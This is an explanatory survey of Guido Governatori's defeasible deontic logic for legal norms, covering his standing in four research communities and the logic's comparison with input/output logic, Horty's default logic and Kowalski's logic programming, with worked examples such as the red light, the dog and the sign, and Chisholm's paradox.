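# Guido Governatori and defeasible deontic logic: standing, rivals and criticism

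## Governatori's logic and his standing in four research communities

Guido Governatori is a logician and computer scientist who builds formal models of law. With Antonino Rotolo, of the University of Bologna, he developed defeasible deontic logic, a rule-based formalism for working out what a body of norms requires and permits in a particular case. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. A rule or conclusion is defeasible if it holds unless something overrides it. Most legal rules are defeasible. A statute lays down a duty, exceptions to it and a penalty for ignoring it, and a formal language for law must be able to express all three.

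Governatori earned a first degree in philosophy at Bologna in 1993 and a doctorate in legal informatics there in 1997, according to his CQUniversity staff profile, *Guido Governatori*. He has spent most of his career in Australia, at Griffith University, the Queensland University of Technology, the University of Queensland and Charles Sturt University, and at the research organisations NICTA and CSIRO's Data61. As of April 2026 he was a professor of information and communication technology at CQUniversity.

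Four overlapping communities form the natural audience for his logic. DEON, a conference held roughly every two years since 1991, is the main venue for deontic logic proper and draws philosophers as well as computer scientists. JURIX, an annual European conference since 1988, covers the representation of legal knowledge in computers. ICAIL, the International Conference on AI and Law, has met in odd-numbered years since 1987 and covers the whole field, including text retrieval and reasoning from precedent. Bench-Capon, Araszkiewicz and colleagues (2012), in *A history of AI and Law in 50 papers*, call it the only truly international conference on the subject. The NorMAS workshops deal with normative multi-agent systems, in which autonomous agents are subject to norms but can violate them.

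### Facts, rules and priorities

Governatori and Rotolo built the logic by adding obligations, permissions and an account of violation to Donald Nute's defeasible logic, a general formalism for rules with exceptions. *Avoiding Pragmatic Oddity* (Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo, 2022) describes a theory in the logic as a set of facts, a set of rules, and a superiority relation, which determines which rule prevails when two applicable rules conflict. Facts are undisputed statements, either positive, such as *redLight*, or negative. Whoever writes the theory also supplies the superiority relation.

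Rules differ in strength. With a strict rule (→), the conclusion holds whenever the premises do. With a defeasible rule (⇒), it holds if the premises do and every applicable rule for the opposite conclusion is beaten. A defeater (⤳) can block the opposite of its conclusion but cannot establish the conclusion itself. Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues use a defeater to model a derogation in *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic* (JURIX 2005). Suppose a national rule sets income tax at 30 per cent and a later provision sets it at 25 per cent for residents of Emilia-Romagna. They write the later provision as two rules, one giving the new rate and a defeater blocking the old one.

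Rules also differ in the kind of conclusion they give. Constitutive rules define terms, for example that a person under eighteen counts as a minor. Obligation rules (⇒ₒ) yield duties, and permission rules (⇒ₚ) yield permissions. The rule *vehicle, redLight* ⇒ₒ *stop* and the two facts together yield O *stop*, "it is obligatory to stop". Nothing follows about whether the vehicle stops. A theory can contain both O *stop* and ¬*stop* without contradiction, and the combination is a violation. Two permission rules never conflict, since one may be free both to do something and not to do it. A permission rule conflicts only with a contrary obligation.

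Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, use an example to show that exceptions cannot all be written as contrary obligations. The law forbids U-turns at traffic lights except where a sign permits them. If the sign triggers an obligation rule for turning, and that rule is the stronger, the driver has to make a U-turn. If neither rule is stronger, they block each other, and the driver has only a weak permission to turn, which follows from the absence of a prohibition. Strong permission needs an explicit norm, which a defeater or a permission rule can express without creating a duty.

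### The proof method and the red light

Every conclusion in the logic carries a tag. The tag +∂ₒ *q* means that *q* is defeasibly provable as an obligation, and −∂ₒ *q* means that one can show there is no such proof. The tags +∂ₚ and −∂ₚ do the same for permission. Governatori and his co-authors call the negative result refutation, but refuting the obligation to stop does not establish an obligation to drive on. In some theories, one can neither prove nor refute an obligation. This happens, for example, when the only rule for an obligation has that same obligation as its premise, because the search for a proof is circular.

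A proof has three phases.

1. Find an argument for the conclusion, meaning a rule of the right kind whose premises one has already proved.
2. Collect all the counterarguments, meaning every rule for the opposite conclusion.
3. Rebut each of them, either by refuting one of its premises, so that the rule drops out, or by producing an applicable rule for one's own side that is superior to it.

The rule that rebuts a counterargument need not be the one that first supported the conclusion. Several rules for a conclusion can defeat several rules against it, each defeating a different one, even if no single rule defeats them all. If any counterargument survives, the conclusion does not follow. The reasoning is sceptical because neither conclusion follows when the conflict is unresolved.

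The traffic example from *Avoiding Pragmatic Oddity* uses two rules and one priority:

- r₁: *vehicle, redLight* ⇒ₒ *stop*
- r₂: *emergency, redLight* ⇒ₚ ¬*stop*
- r₂ > r₁

Under the proof conditions for permission that Governatori and colleagues set out in 2012, the results are these.

| Situation at the red light | Obligation to stop | Explicit permission not to stop | Weak permission not to stop |
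|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vehicle | proved | refuted | no |
| Emergency vehicle, r₂ > r₁ | refuted | proved | yes |
| Emergency vehicle, no priority stated | refuted | refuted | yes |

For the ordinary vehicle, r₁ is the argument for stopping. The only counterargument, r₂, does not apply because there is no emergency. So the driver must stop, and the explicit permission fails.

Both rules apply to the ambulance. The proof of the permission starts from r₂ and rebuts the counterargument, r₁, because r₂ is superior. The obligation to stop cannot be proved, because r₂ opposes it and no rule that obliges the driver to stop is superior to r₂. No rule requires anyone to drive through the light either, so an ambulance driver who prefers to stop may do so.

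The last row removes r₂ > r₁, so neither rule can override the other. The obligation to stop disappears, but so does the explicit permission, leaving only weak permission. A drafter who forgot to state the priority would accidentally release ambulances from the duty to stop without explicitly permitting them to go. The difference matters if another rule in the theory has that explicit permission among its premises.

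### Violations and compensation chains

Suppose an ordinary driver runs the light. The duty to stop is still in force, and the law typically adds another, such as a duty to pay a fine. An obligation that takes effect when another is violated is called a contrary-to-duty obligation. Roderick Chisholm drew attention to such obligations in 1963, and they have troubled deontic logicians ever since, because standard systems derive contradictions or absurdities from ordinary sets of them.

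Governatori and Rotolo represent them with compensation chains. An expression *a* ⊗ *b* in the conclusion of an obligation rule means that *a* is obligatory and that, if *a* is violated, *b* becomes obligatory and compensates for the violation. Under the proof conditions, one may use the rule to derive O *b* only after proving both O *a* and ¬*a*. In a longer chain, violating *b* creates a third obligation, and so on. The chain provides no compensation for violating its last element.

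Section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 shows the pieces working together. The section forbids engaging in credit activity without a licence and sets a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units. In the 2012 paper the formal version takes two rules:

- r₁: ⇒ₒ ¬*CreditActivity* ⊗ *2000CivilPenaltyUnits*
- r₂: *CreditLicence* ⇒ₚ *CreditActivity*, with r₂ > r₁

A licensed lender may lend. An unlicensed one who lends anyway owes the penalty.

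One could write a contrary-to-duty obligation without ⊗, as a separate rule ¬*a* ⇒ₒ *b*. Unlike a ⊗ chain, this rule makes *b* obligatory whenever *a* is false, even if *a* was never a duty. The two forms also differ on compliance. Suppose a contract requires a customer to pay within seven days, failing that to pay 5 per cent interest, and failing that 10 per cent. A customer who ends up paying the 10 per cent has broken two norms under the separate rules, but under the chain has complied with the contract, though less than ideally. Governatori and colleagues think the second result is the legally sensible one, but this is a claim about what ⊗ means and is open to argument.

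The method is also computationally efficient. The 2012 system, which covers obligations and both sorts of permission, has linear complexity, meaning that the computation required grows in proportion to the size of the theory. The 2022 extension, which adds joint obligations to do *a* and *b* together, still has polynomial complexity.

### Agents with beliefs, intentions and obligations

The rules described so far represent a legal code. In "BIO logical agents", published in 2008 after an earlier version at a 2007 seminar on normative multi-agent systems, Governatori and Rotolo used the same formal methods to describe an agent who has to live under such a code. BIO stands for beliefs, intentions and obligations. The paper follows an existing agent design, BOID, which also includes desires. It gives each attitude its own kind of rule, so that each conclusion is labelled as something the agent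 believes, intends or ought to do. Rules for one attitude can also support conclusions about another. If an agent intends one thing and has a belief rule linking it to a second thing it brings about, the theory can treat the agent as intending the second as well.

Conflicts between attitudes are then conflicts between rules, and the way a theory settles them defines a type of agent. A driver at the red light, for example, may intend to cross the junction. If the driver is a *social* agent, obligations prevail over intentions and the intention to cross fails. With the opposite ordering, the intention survives and a violation follows. Governatori and Rotolo concluded that the notion of a social agent either needs more complex computation or has philosophical drawbacks. It is still Governatori's main contribution to the theory of normative multi-agent systems, because it makes following norms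 part of the agent's deliberation, whereas a compliance checker would only inspect the result.

### Evidence of influence

The publication list *Guido Governatori*, compiled from a bibliographic database, had at least 335 papers as of December 2025, including 27 at JURIX, 17 at ICAIL and 11 at DEON. These counts show how much he published but are weak evidence of whether anyone else took up the ideas.

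The list has at least one JURIX paper by Governatori for every year from 2010 to 2024. His profile shows one JURIX prize, the 2016 award for best student paper, which he shared with Alessandra Malerba. The prize is weaker evidence of his standing than it looks, because it presumably honours her work at least as much as his.

Governatori had papers at ten of the twelve ICAIL conferences between 2001 and 2023. He had none in 2017, but he edited that year's proceedings (according to the record for Parent and van der Torre (2017), *The pragmatic oddity in a norm-based semantics*). He also edits the norms and agents section of the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. A research community does not usually give these positions of trust to someone it regards as marginal.

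The anniversary article by Bench-Capon and colleagues, however, looks back over ICAIL's first thirteen conferences through fifty papers, none of them by Governatori, as the contents list in IAAIL's *ICAIL25* confirms. The article is not a ranking. Its 24 authors, including Governatori, each wrote about papers that had meant something to them, and nearly all of them chose other people's. Dates alone do not explain the omission, since eighteen of the fifty papers appeared in 2001 or later, and by 2011 he had seven ICAIL papers that a colleague could have picked. His own two commentaries cover the two ingredients of defeasible deontic logic, which are the formalisation of norms (Henning Herrestad's 1991 paper) and legal reasoning in which new information can overturn old conclusions (Giovanni Sartor's 1993 model).

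Governatori has a clear standing as an organiser among researchers on normative multi-agent systems. He won the best-paper award at NorMAS 2008, where the *Guido Governatori* list records only one paper of his, on how to represent the repeal and annulment of laws over time. In 2012 some forty specialists met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany for the third seminar there on the subject, and he and Andrighetto were two of the four editors of the resulting book, *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2013). It is less clear whether the community had adopted his logic. He contributed to the book's chapter on applications, and Rotolo to the one on definitions, but the chapter that introduces deontic logic has eleven authors and neither man is among them.

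In deontic logic itself, he co-edits the Deontic Logic Corner of the *Journal of Logic and Computation*, and with Rotolo and Sartor he wrote the chapter on logic and law in the second volume of the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2021). The chapter is probably stronger evidence of his standing than his eleven DEON papers, because the volume's editors included John Horty, whose default deontic logic is a rival to his own, and Leendert van der Torre, who devised another rival, input/output logic, with David Makinson. But the chapter is about law, which suggests that deontic logicians see him more as an expert on legal applications than as the source of a general theory.

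The survey *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) supports the same conclusion. It presents LogiKEy, a framework for testing deontic logics with automated theorem provers, and describes a family of "norm-based" logics, which start from an explicit list of conditional norms and determine which apply. Defeasible deontic logic fits that description well, but the survey's examples are input/output logic, Horty's theory of reasons and Jörg Hansen's logic of prioritised conditional obligations. The choice may partly reflect the fact that van der Torre has a logic of his own in this field.

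Benzmüller and colleagues do cite Governatori, although they leave his logic out of their examples of the main theories. They take the two most elementary things a framework for law must support, defeasibility and the distinction between constitutive and prescriptive rules, from a 2011 article on the legal markup language LegalRuleML that Governatori and Rotolo co-wrote. Later they mention a reasoner for defeasible modal logic that Governatori's team built, and judge it less flexible than LogiKEy because users cannot easily switch between different systems of normative reasoning.

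The logic has also spread through collaboration. In 2021 Governatori worked with Emery Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci and Agata Ciabattoni, of the Vienna University of Technology, on a "normative supervisor" for reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. The supervisor uses a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic to check the agent's possible actions against a set of norms while it runs. They tried it on a version of Pac-Man in which eating ghosts is forbidden. Neufeld used the supervisor again in a 2022 paper without Governatori, a modest sign of uptake beyond his own papers.

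Governatori's CQUniversity profile lists two Test of Time awards from the business process management conference (BPM), which is outside the four communities. BPM gives the award to papers that have held up about a decade later, so these two are the best measure of lasting influence among the awards on his profile. The 2017 award went to a 2007 paper, evidently the one on modelling control objectives for business process compliance, which is close to his work on norms. The 2025 award went to a 2016 paper that seems to be about running business processes on a blockchain, so it is little evidence of how his logic has been received.

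## Input/output logic and Horty's default logic

Input/output logic, John Horty's default deontic logic and defeasible deontic logic are all norm-based. They differ on what remains of a duty after someone violates it, what to conclude when two norms conflict, and whether the logical consequences of an obligation are also obligatory.

### Norms as pairs

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre built input/output logic on the view that people can obey or break a norm, but it makes no sense to call a norm true or false. Philosophers widely accept this, yet deontic logicians continued to negate norms and join them with "and" as if they were statements. In *What is Input/Output Logic?* (2003), Makinson and van der Torre trace the objection to this practice back to the 1930s.

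Their remedy is to keep norms out of formulas. A norm is an ordered pair (*a*, *x*), where *x* is what the norm requires when condition *a* holds. A code *G* is a set of such pairs. It takes facts as input and gives obligations as output, and logic is used only to prepare the input and unpack the output.

Standard deontic logic represents the obligations that hold in a situation but not the norms behind them. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, think this limitation matters especially for normative multi-agent systems, where agents decide whether to follow explicit norms and may also be able to change them.

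The simplest operation is

out₁(*G*, *A*) = Cn(*G*(Cn(*A*)))

where Cn stands for "all the logical consequences of". One takes the facts *A* and everything that follows from them, collects what each applicable norm requires, and adds everything that follows from those requirements. The facts do not automatically reappear as obligations, so the presence of a dog does not mean that there ought to be one.

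Makinson and van der Torre call this "simple-minded output" and add two optional features. With reasoning by cases (out₂), if dog owners must have a fence and goat owners must have a fence, then anyone who has a dog or a goat must have a fence, even if nobody knows which animal it is. With reuse of outputs (out₃), if dog owners must have a fence and any fence they have must be white, then a dog owner must have a white fence, even before building one. The strongest operation, out₄, has both features.

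Input/output logic needs an addition to handle violations. Suppose one rule bans fences and dogs at a cottage, and a second requires a fence and a warning sign wherever there is a dog. Once there is a dog, simple-minded output both requires and forbids the fence. *Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (2001), also by Makinson and van der Torre, solves this by finding the largest subsets of the norms whose output is consistent with the facts, and keeping only what those subsets yield. In this example, the ban is dropped, and the fence and the sign remain obligatory. If there are several largest subsets, one can keep what their outputs have in common, pool the outputs, or use only one of them.

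Makinson and van der Torre acknowledge that the result can depend on how the norms are written. If a drafter splits the ban into "no fence" and "no dog", there are two largest subsets, one forbidding the fence and the other requiring it, even though the code seems to mean the same as before. They considered splitting every norm in this way before starting, but thought it "looks suspiciously like hacking".

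### Reasons and extensions

Horty built on Raymond Reiter's default logic of 1980, a theory of drawing plausible conclusions from incomplete information. A default rule supports its conclusion if its premise holds and nothing contradicts the conclusion. Horty treats the premise as a reason for the conclusion, and one reason can outweigh another.

In *Reasons as Defaults*, Horty accepts a rule if its premise holds, its conclusion is consistent with the facts and the other accepted conclusions, and no stronger applicable rule supports the opposite. An extension consists of everything that follows from the facts together with one stable set of accepted rules.

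Conflicting rules with no priority between them give rise to more than one extension. Suppose one police officer waves a driver to the left and another waves the same driver to the right. One extension has the driver turning left and the other has the driver turning right. Horty offers two accounts of what the driver ought to do:

- On the conflict account, the driver ought to do whatever is in *some* extension. The driver ought to turn left and ought to turn right, which is a real dilemma. There is no obligation to do both at once, because no extension contains both.
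- On the disjunctive account, the driver ought to do only what is in *every* extension, which here means turning left or right.

The strongest argument for working with extensions comes from Bas van Fraassen's puzzle about dilemmas. Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, illustrate it with two commands: honour your father or your mother, and do not honour your mother. It should follow that you must honour your father. One derives this by combining the two obligations and then dropping the part about the mother.

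If one allows both steps freely, however, a single dilemma makes everything obligatory. Suppose *a* is obligatory and so is ¬*a*. Then O *a* gives O(*a* ∨ *b*) for any *b*. Combining this with O ¬*a* gives O(¬*a* ∧ *b*), and so O *b*. Ruling out inconsistent combinations does not prevent this, since every formula in the derivation is consistent.

Extensions block the derivation but keep the good inference. The two commands about parents fit into one extension, so the duty to honour the father follows. In a dilemma, *a* and ¬*a* fall into different extensions, so they cannot be combined. Horty (2002) notes in *Skepticism and floating conclusions* that default logic with a deontic reading corresponds to a logic that van Fraassen had suggested.

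The two rivals to Governatori's logic are also closely related to each other. Makinson and van der Torre proved that, for default rules without priorities, Reiter's extensions are exactly the largest of the constrained outputs if one uses out₃ and lets facts reappear as outputs.

### The dog and the sign

Governatori and colleagues take their main example from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot:

1. There should be no dog.
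2. If there is a dog, there should be a warning sign.
3. There is a dog.

In input/output logic, the norms are (⊤, ¬*dog*) and (*dog*, *sign*), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds. Simple-minded output makes it obligatory to have no dog, to have a sign, and to have no dog and a sign together. The constraint removes the first norm because it conflicts with the fact that there is a dog, so only the sign remains obligatory. Makinson and van der Torre discuss a nearly identical case and are unsure about it. Dropping the ban seems right if the dog is there for good, but wrong if the owner could still remove it.

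The constraint becomes necessary with a fourth sentence that Pigozzi and van der Torre include, "if there is no dog, there should be no sign". If outputs are reusable, the ban leads to "no dog", which leads to "no sign", so the sign is both required and forbidden. Under the constraint, the sign is required and not forbidden.

Horty's approach gives much the same result. The presence of the dog contradicts the conclusion of the first default rule, so the rule fails. There is one extension, containing the dog and the sign, so the owner ought to put up the sign on either of Horty's accounts. Because extensions include the facts, read literally they also imply that there ought to be a dog, so one has to set aside whatever follows from the facts alone. Defenders of older logics with a similar feature dismiss it as a harmless borderline case, according to Parent and van der Torre, who think it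 makes violations harder to represent.

In defeasible deontic logic, the rules are ⇒ₒ ¬*dog* and *dog* ⇒ₒ *sign*. Given the fact *dog*, both obligations are provable, even though *dog* violates the first.

| Approach | Obligation to have no dog | Obligation to have a sign | Obligation to have both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-minded output | yes | yes | yes |
| Constrained output | no | yes | no |
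| Horty's default rules | no | yes | no |
| Defeasible deontic logic, with the 2019 proof condition | yes | yes | no |

Governatori's result is the most useful for checking compliance. An owner who puts up a sign has done everything that constrained output requires, even though the dog's presence still breaks the rules. This is relevant to input/output logic too, because *Detachment in Normative Systems* lists violation detection among ten properties that a method for normative reasoning should have.

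### The pragmatic oddity

Prakken and Sergot used the example in 1996 against standard deontic logic, in which something is obligatory if it holds in all ideal worlds. Every ideal world would then have no dog and also a sign warning of one. They called this the "pragmatic oddity". Their solution was to attach a context to the obligation to have a sign, so that it reads "given the less than ideal situation of having a dog, there should be a sign". This does not imply a plain obligation to have a sign, so it does not combine with the obligation to have no dog.

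In their 2017 ICAIL paper, Parent and van der Torre applied the idea to logics based on explicit norms. They argued that primary and secondary obligations are of different kinds and should not aggregate. They presented two logics, which differ in how they represent normative conflicts, and gave sound and complete proof systems for both.

Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity*, adopted the restriction. They see nothing odd in two obligations being in force at once. What is odd is the combined obligation, because nobody could comply with it. One could avoid the problem by giving up aggregation entirely, but that would also block harmless combinations. Their proof condition allows O(*a* ∧ *b*) only if one has proved O *a* and O *b* separately, and the violation of either does not appear in the proof before the other obligation does. With the dog, the proof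 runs as follows:

1. There is a dog (fact).
2. There ought to be no dog (first rule).
3. There ought to be a sign (second rule and line 1).

The two obligations cannot combine because the violation in line 1 comes before the obligation in line 3. The test checks whether one particular obligation depends on the violation of another, so it draws finer distinctions than sorting obligations into primary and secondary. Suppose *a* ⊗ *b* and *c* ⊗ *e* are unrelated compensation chains, and someone has violated both *a* and *c*. The secondary obligations *b* and *e* may combine, and so may *a* and *e*.

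A weakness of the 2019 condition is that it depends on the order of the steps in a proof. Suppose a second by-law requires a sign at every cottage, whether or not there is a dog. The sign is then obligatory anyway, but the combined obligation follows only if one proves the duty to have a sign before mentioning the dog. The order can also affect later conclusions, because a combined obligation may be a premise of another rule.

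Governatori and Rotolo knew that more than one proof was possible, and they fixed the problem in the 2022 paper, written with Silvano Colombo Tosatto. Their new method builds up the conclusions in stages, starting from the empty set. To test whether an obligation is independent of a violation, they delete the facts and rules that establish the violation and check whether the obligation still follows. Without the fact that there is a dog, the original duty to have a sign no longer follows, so it depended on the violation. With the second by-law, the duty still follows, and the obligations may combine.

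This is the clearest case of Governatori's group taking an idea from the input/output side, and the people involved knew each other well. Van der Torre and Governatori were among the editors of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, and in 2010 they published a paper on legal interpretation with Rotolo and Guido Boella. At the 2023 DEON conference, Governatori and Rotolo were on the programme committee that van der Torre co-chaired, and Horty was a keynote speaker (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues 2023, the conference proceedings, *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*). Governatori and colleagues credit Horty, van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan with defending the principle that reasoning about violations needs defeasible methods.

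### Conflicting norms and logical consequences

Governatori and Mullins (2019), in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, ask what any defeasible deontic logic should conclude when norms conflict. Suppose one norm makes *a* obligatory, another makes ¬*a* obligatory, and nothing resolves the conflict. A sceptical reasoner derives neither obligation. Whether *a* is permitted may still matter, because a third norm may be conditional on that permission.

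They consider three answers: both *a* and ¬*a* are permitted, neither is, or the logic leaves a gap. They choose the first. They reject a gap because a judge has to decide whether the third norm applies, and they reject the answer that neither is permitted because they assume that the legal system is consistent and has principles for resolving conflicts. The argument against a gap is good, but the rest depends heavily on the assumption of consistency. In Horty's conflict account, by contrast, both *a* and ¬*a* are obligatory, and the agent will do wrong either way.

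Governatori and Mullins also ask whether obligations extend to their logical consequences. In input/output logic they do, because the last step of every operation adds whatever follows from the requirements. A ban on camping in the street at any time therefore includes a ban on camping there on Thursday night. The philosopher Lou Goble defends this kind of inference, since the lack of a specific rule about Thursdays would hardly excuse a camper. John Broome replies that the camper has broken the ban on camping at any time, and that no separate Thursday ban exists.

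Governatori and Mullins support Broome by adding a norm that permits camping on Tuesdays. If the general ban strictly implied a Tuesday ban, the implied ban would contradict this permission. They suggest treating the inference as a defeasible rule, so that what follows from an obligation is normally obligatory too, unless a more specific norm overrides it.

They do need a rule of this kind. Suppose campers must not light fires and park rangers must light theirs with a gas burner. People see a conflict for a ranger who is camping, but the two norms formally conflict only once one infers from "no fire" that there should be no gas burner. The priority between the norms then decides the outcome.

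The camping example works against strict closure but does not refute input/output logic as a whole. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, report that input/output logic can also represent a permission as an exception to an existing obligation. There is also no direct exchange to report, since Governatori and Mullins argue with Goble and Broome and cite neither Makinson nor Horty.

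Their best evidence is an English case, *J Lauritzen v Wijsmuller* (1990). A company planned to use two ships, *Super Servant 1* and *Super Servant 2*, for two contracts. *Super Servant 2* sank, and the company could no longer perform both. The court held it in breach of the contract it dropped and ordered it to pay damages. So both obligations were in force, even though the company could not fulfil both. Defeasible deontic logic gives this result because only directly opposite conclusions, such as *a* and ¬*a*, block each other. Horty's conflict account gives it too, but his disjunctive account yields only a duty to perform one contract or the other, which would not explain the damages.

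The case also exposes a limit in Governatori and Rotolo's solution to the pragmatic oddity. Their proof condition prevents duties from combining only when one depends on a violation of the other. Neither contractual duty does, so the two can combine into a duty to perform both contracts, which is the sort of impossible obligation that Governatori and Rotolo wanted to avoid.

### Floating conclusions

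The cost of scepticism shows up in a theory with four rules:

- by default, *p*
- by default, ¬*p*
- if *p*, then *q*
- if ¬*p*, then *q*

In defeasible logic, the rules for *p* and ¬*p* block each other, so neither conclusion is provable. Both rules for *q* then have a premise that cannot be proved, so *q* is not provable either. Default logic produces two extensions, one with *p* and *q* and the other with ¬*p* and *q*. Since *q* is in both, a reasoner who accepts whatever all extensions share will accept it. Logicians call *q* a floating conclusion because conflicting arguments support it in different extensions.

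The best-known example concerns Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers tend to be doves, Republicans tend to be hawks, and both doves and hawks are politically extreme about the use of force. Matthew Ginsberg argued that we should conclude that Nixon was extreme. He raised the example in 1987 against a theory by Horty, Richmond Thomason and David Touretzky, from which that conclusion did not follow. Makinson, who later co-invented input/output logic, agreed with Ginsberg in a paper with Karl Schlechta.

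In a 2002 paper, Horty questions whether floating conclusions should be accepted. He imagines that his parents are dying and each have half a million dollars. He wants to put down a large deposit on a yacht, which he will lose unless he inherits half a million. His very reliable brother writes that their father is leaving his money to the brother and their mother is leaving hers to Horty. His equally reliable sister writes that their mother is leaving her money to the sister and their father is leaving his to Horty. Horty inherits half a million on either account, but the letters contradict each other, and it would be rash to pay the deposit.

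Prakken (2002), in *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning*, replied that such examples improve our understanding of floating conclusions but do not show that the inference is invalid. He thinks the yacht example omits the rule that contradictory testimony undermines the witnesses. In a paper for DEON 2023, Schuster, Broersen and Prakken proposed accepting floating conclusions by default and rejecting them when there is a reason to, for example because the conflict discredits the sources or because the truth may lie in between, as it may have with Nixon. They quote a passage from *Reasons as Defaults* in which Horty considers a similar compromise.

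These doubts are mostly about beliefs and do not apply well to norms. A contradiction between two letters is a reason to suspect both writers, but statutes can conflict and still be valid. The yacht example therefore gives defeasible deontic logic less support than it might seem to. Governatori and Horty do not appear to have argued about this in print.

Schuster and colleagues also give a legal example in which the answer depends on the country. The police find a man with stolen jewellery, and he either stole it or bought it knowing it was stolen, both of which are crimes. A German court can convict him of the lesser offence, but a Dutch court cannot convict him without evidence of which crime he committed. Accepting what all extensions share fits the German rule, and the sceptical result fits the Dutch one. A drafter using defeasible deontic logic for German law would have to add an explicit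 rule for such cases.

Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, reject scepticism more broadly. They credit Horty with linking normative and default reasoning, and argue that a sceptical approach excludes viable obligations too early. In their system, an obligation holds if it belongs to at least one extension. Their objection applies to defeasible deontic logic when two norms require direct opposites, but not in cases like the *Super Servant*, where the logic keeps both duties. But under their alternative, a judge who learns that *a* and ¬*a* are both obligatory still does not know what to conclude. Horty raised the same problem for beliefs, pointing out that a reasoner who learns only that there is good reason to believe Nixon a pacifist, and good reason to believe he is not, does not know which to believe.

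## Kowalski's logic programming and comparisons in use

Input/output logic, Horty's default logic and defeasible deontic logic all separate norms from ordinary facts. Robert Kowalski of Imperial College London, one of the founders of logic programming, thinks this is often unnecessary. In logic programming, a programmer writes facts and if-then rules in a restricted form of ordinary logic, and a computer answers questions by reasoning from them.

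### The British Nationality Act

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues, 1986), the best-known demonstration, translates much of the 1981 Act into rules for the programming language Prolog. Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a citizen if a parent is a citizen or settled there. The Prolog rule uses variables for people and dates: *x* acquires citizenship on date *y* if *x* was born in the United Kingdom on *y*, the Act was in force on *y*, and *x* had a parent who qualified on *y*.

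To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program replaces each defined term with its conditions until it reaches facts a user can supply, such as where he was born. If a condition is vague, the program gives a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character."

The program can also handle exceptions. The Act presumes that an abandoned newborn had a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown", and the program treats that condition as met as long as it cannot prove the contrary. So defeasibility alone is no reason to adopt a deontic logic.

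Sergot and colleagues considered a substantial part of statute law "basically definitional". The Nationality Act fits this view because it mostly defines who is a citizen, not what citizens must do. They chose it partly because it was self-contained and had not yet generated any case law. Their success with the Act is good evidence about constitutive rules but weak evidence about duties and penalties.

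### Obligations as goals

Kowalski and Satoh's *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction* (2018) starts from Herbert Bohnert's 1945 proposal that the command "do *a*" is short for "do *a*, or else *s*", where *s* is something unpleasant. On this view, a rule that motorcyclists should wear helmets leaves riders a choice between wearing one and risking something worse than the discomfort of wearing it.

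Their framework has four parts:

- a logic program *P*, which contains facts and definitions
- a set of goals *G*, which must all come out true
- a set *A* of possible assumptions, such as the actions open to an agent
- an ordering <, which ranks some outcomes above others

The task is to choose assumptions from *A* that, together with *P*, make every goal true, with no other choice giving a better outcome. Something is obligatory if it is true in all the best outcomes.

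Kowalski and Satoh apply this to Chisholm's contrary-to-duty example:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be the case that he tells them in advance if he goes.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

In standard deontic logic, the first two sentences imply that Jones ought to tell them and the last two imply that he ought not to, but the logic does not allow both obligations to hold.

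In the simpler of their two versions, *P* is empty. The goals are *go* → *tell* and ¬*go* → ¬*tell*. The possible assumptions are *go* and *tell*, so there are four choices. Any outcome in which Jones goes is better than any in which he does not.

| Assumptions | *go* → *tell* | ¬*go* → ¬*tell* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | true | true | meets the goals |
| *go* | false | true | fails |
| *tell* | true | false | fails |
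| *go*, *tell* | true | true | meets the goals, and is best |

Jones therefore ought to go and ought to tell. When it turns out that he is not going, one removes *go* from the possible assumptions, and only the first row then meets the goals, so he ought not to tell. The duties to tell and not to tell do not contradict each other because they belong to different stages.

The drawback is that the framework now also implies that Jones ought *not* to go, since he doesn't go in the only outcome left. Their second version replaces the duty to go with the goal "*go* or *sanction₁*", and treats the other duties likewise. If Jones stays at home, the best outcome contains *sanction₁*, which at least shows that he has broken a duty, but the framework still implies that he ought not to go. In defeasible deontic logic, with the rules ⇒ₒ *go*, *go* ⇒ₒ *tell* and ¬*go* ⇒ₒ ¬*tell*, he still ought to have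 gone, and he ought not to tell.

Kowalski and Satoh reply that oddities of this kind arise because deontic logicians ask which obligations follow from which others, when they should ask how an agent can satisfy the obligations it has. Their clearest example is Ross's paradox. If you ought to mail a letter, then in standard deontic logic you ought to mail it or burn it, so you could seemingly do your duty by burning it. The same obligation follows in their framework, but in the best outcome you mail the letter and don't burn it, so burning it is not a way to comply.

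This is a good answer for an agent planning what to do. It is less helpful to a judge, who has to establish what obligations followed from the norms and whether the person met them.

Their formulas also cannot contain an obligation or permission inside the condition of a rule. They defend this by citing SBVR, an industry standard for writing business rules, according to which most such rules contain a single deontic expression governing the whole sentence. Statutes are not always so simple, as Governatori's privacy example below shows.

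Kowalski and Satoh mention Governatori and Rotolo in only one sentence, where they compare the ⊗ operator to the order in which Prolog tries its rules. They think a fixed order is enough for many practical purposes, but would rather keep preferences outside the logic so that an agent can take the circumstances into account. They thank Governatori for comments on a draft and explicitly decline to make a detailed comparison with defeasible deontic logics.

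### When a logic needs obligations

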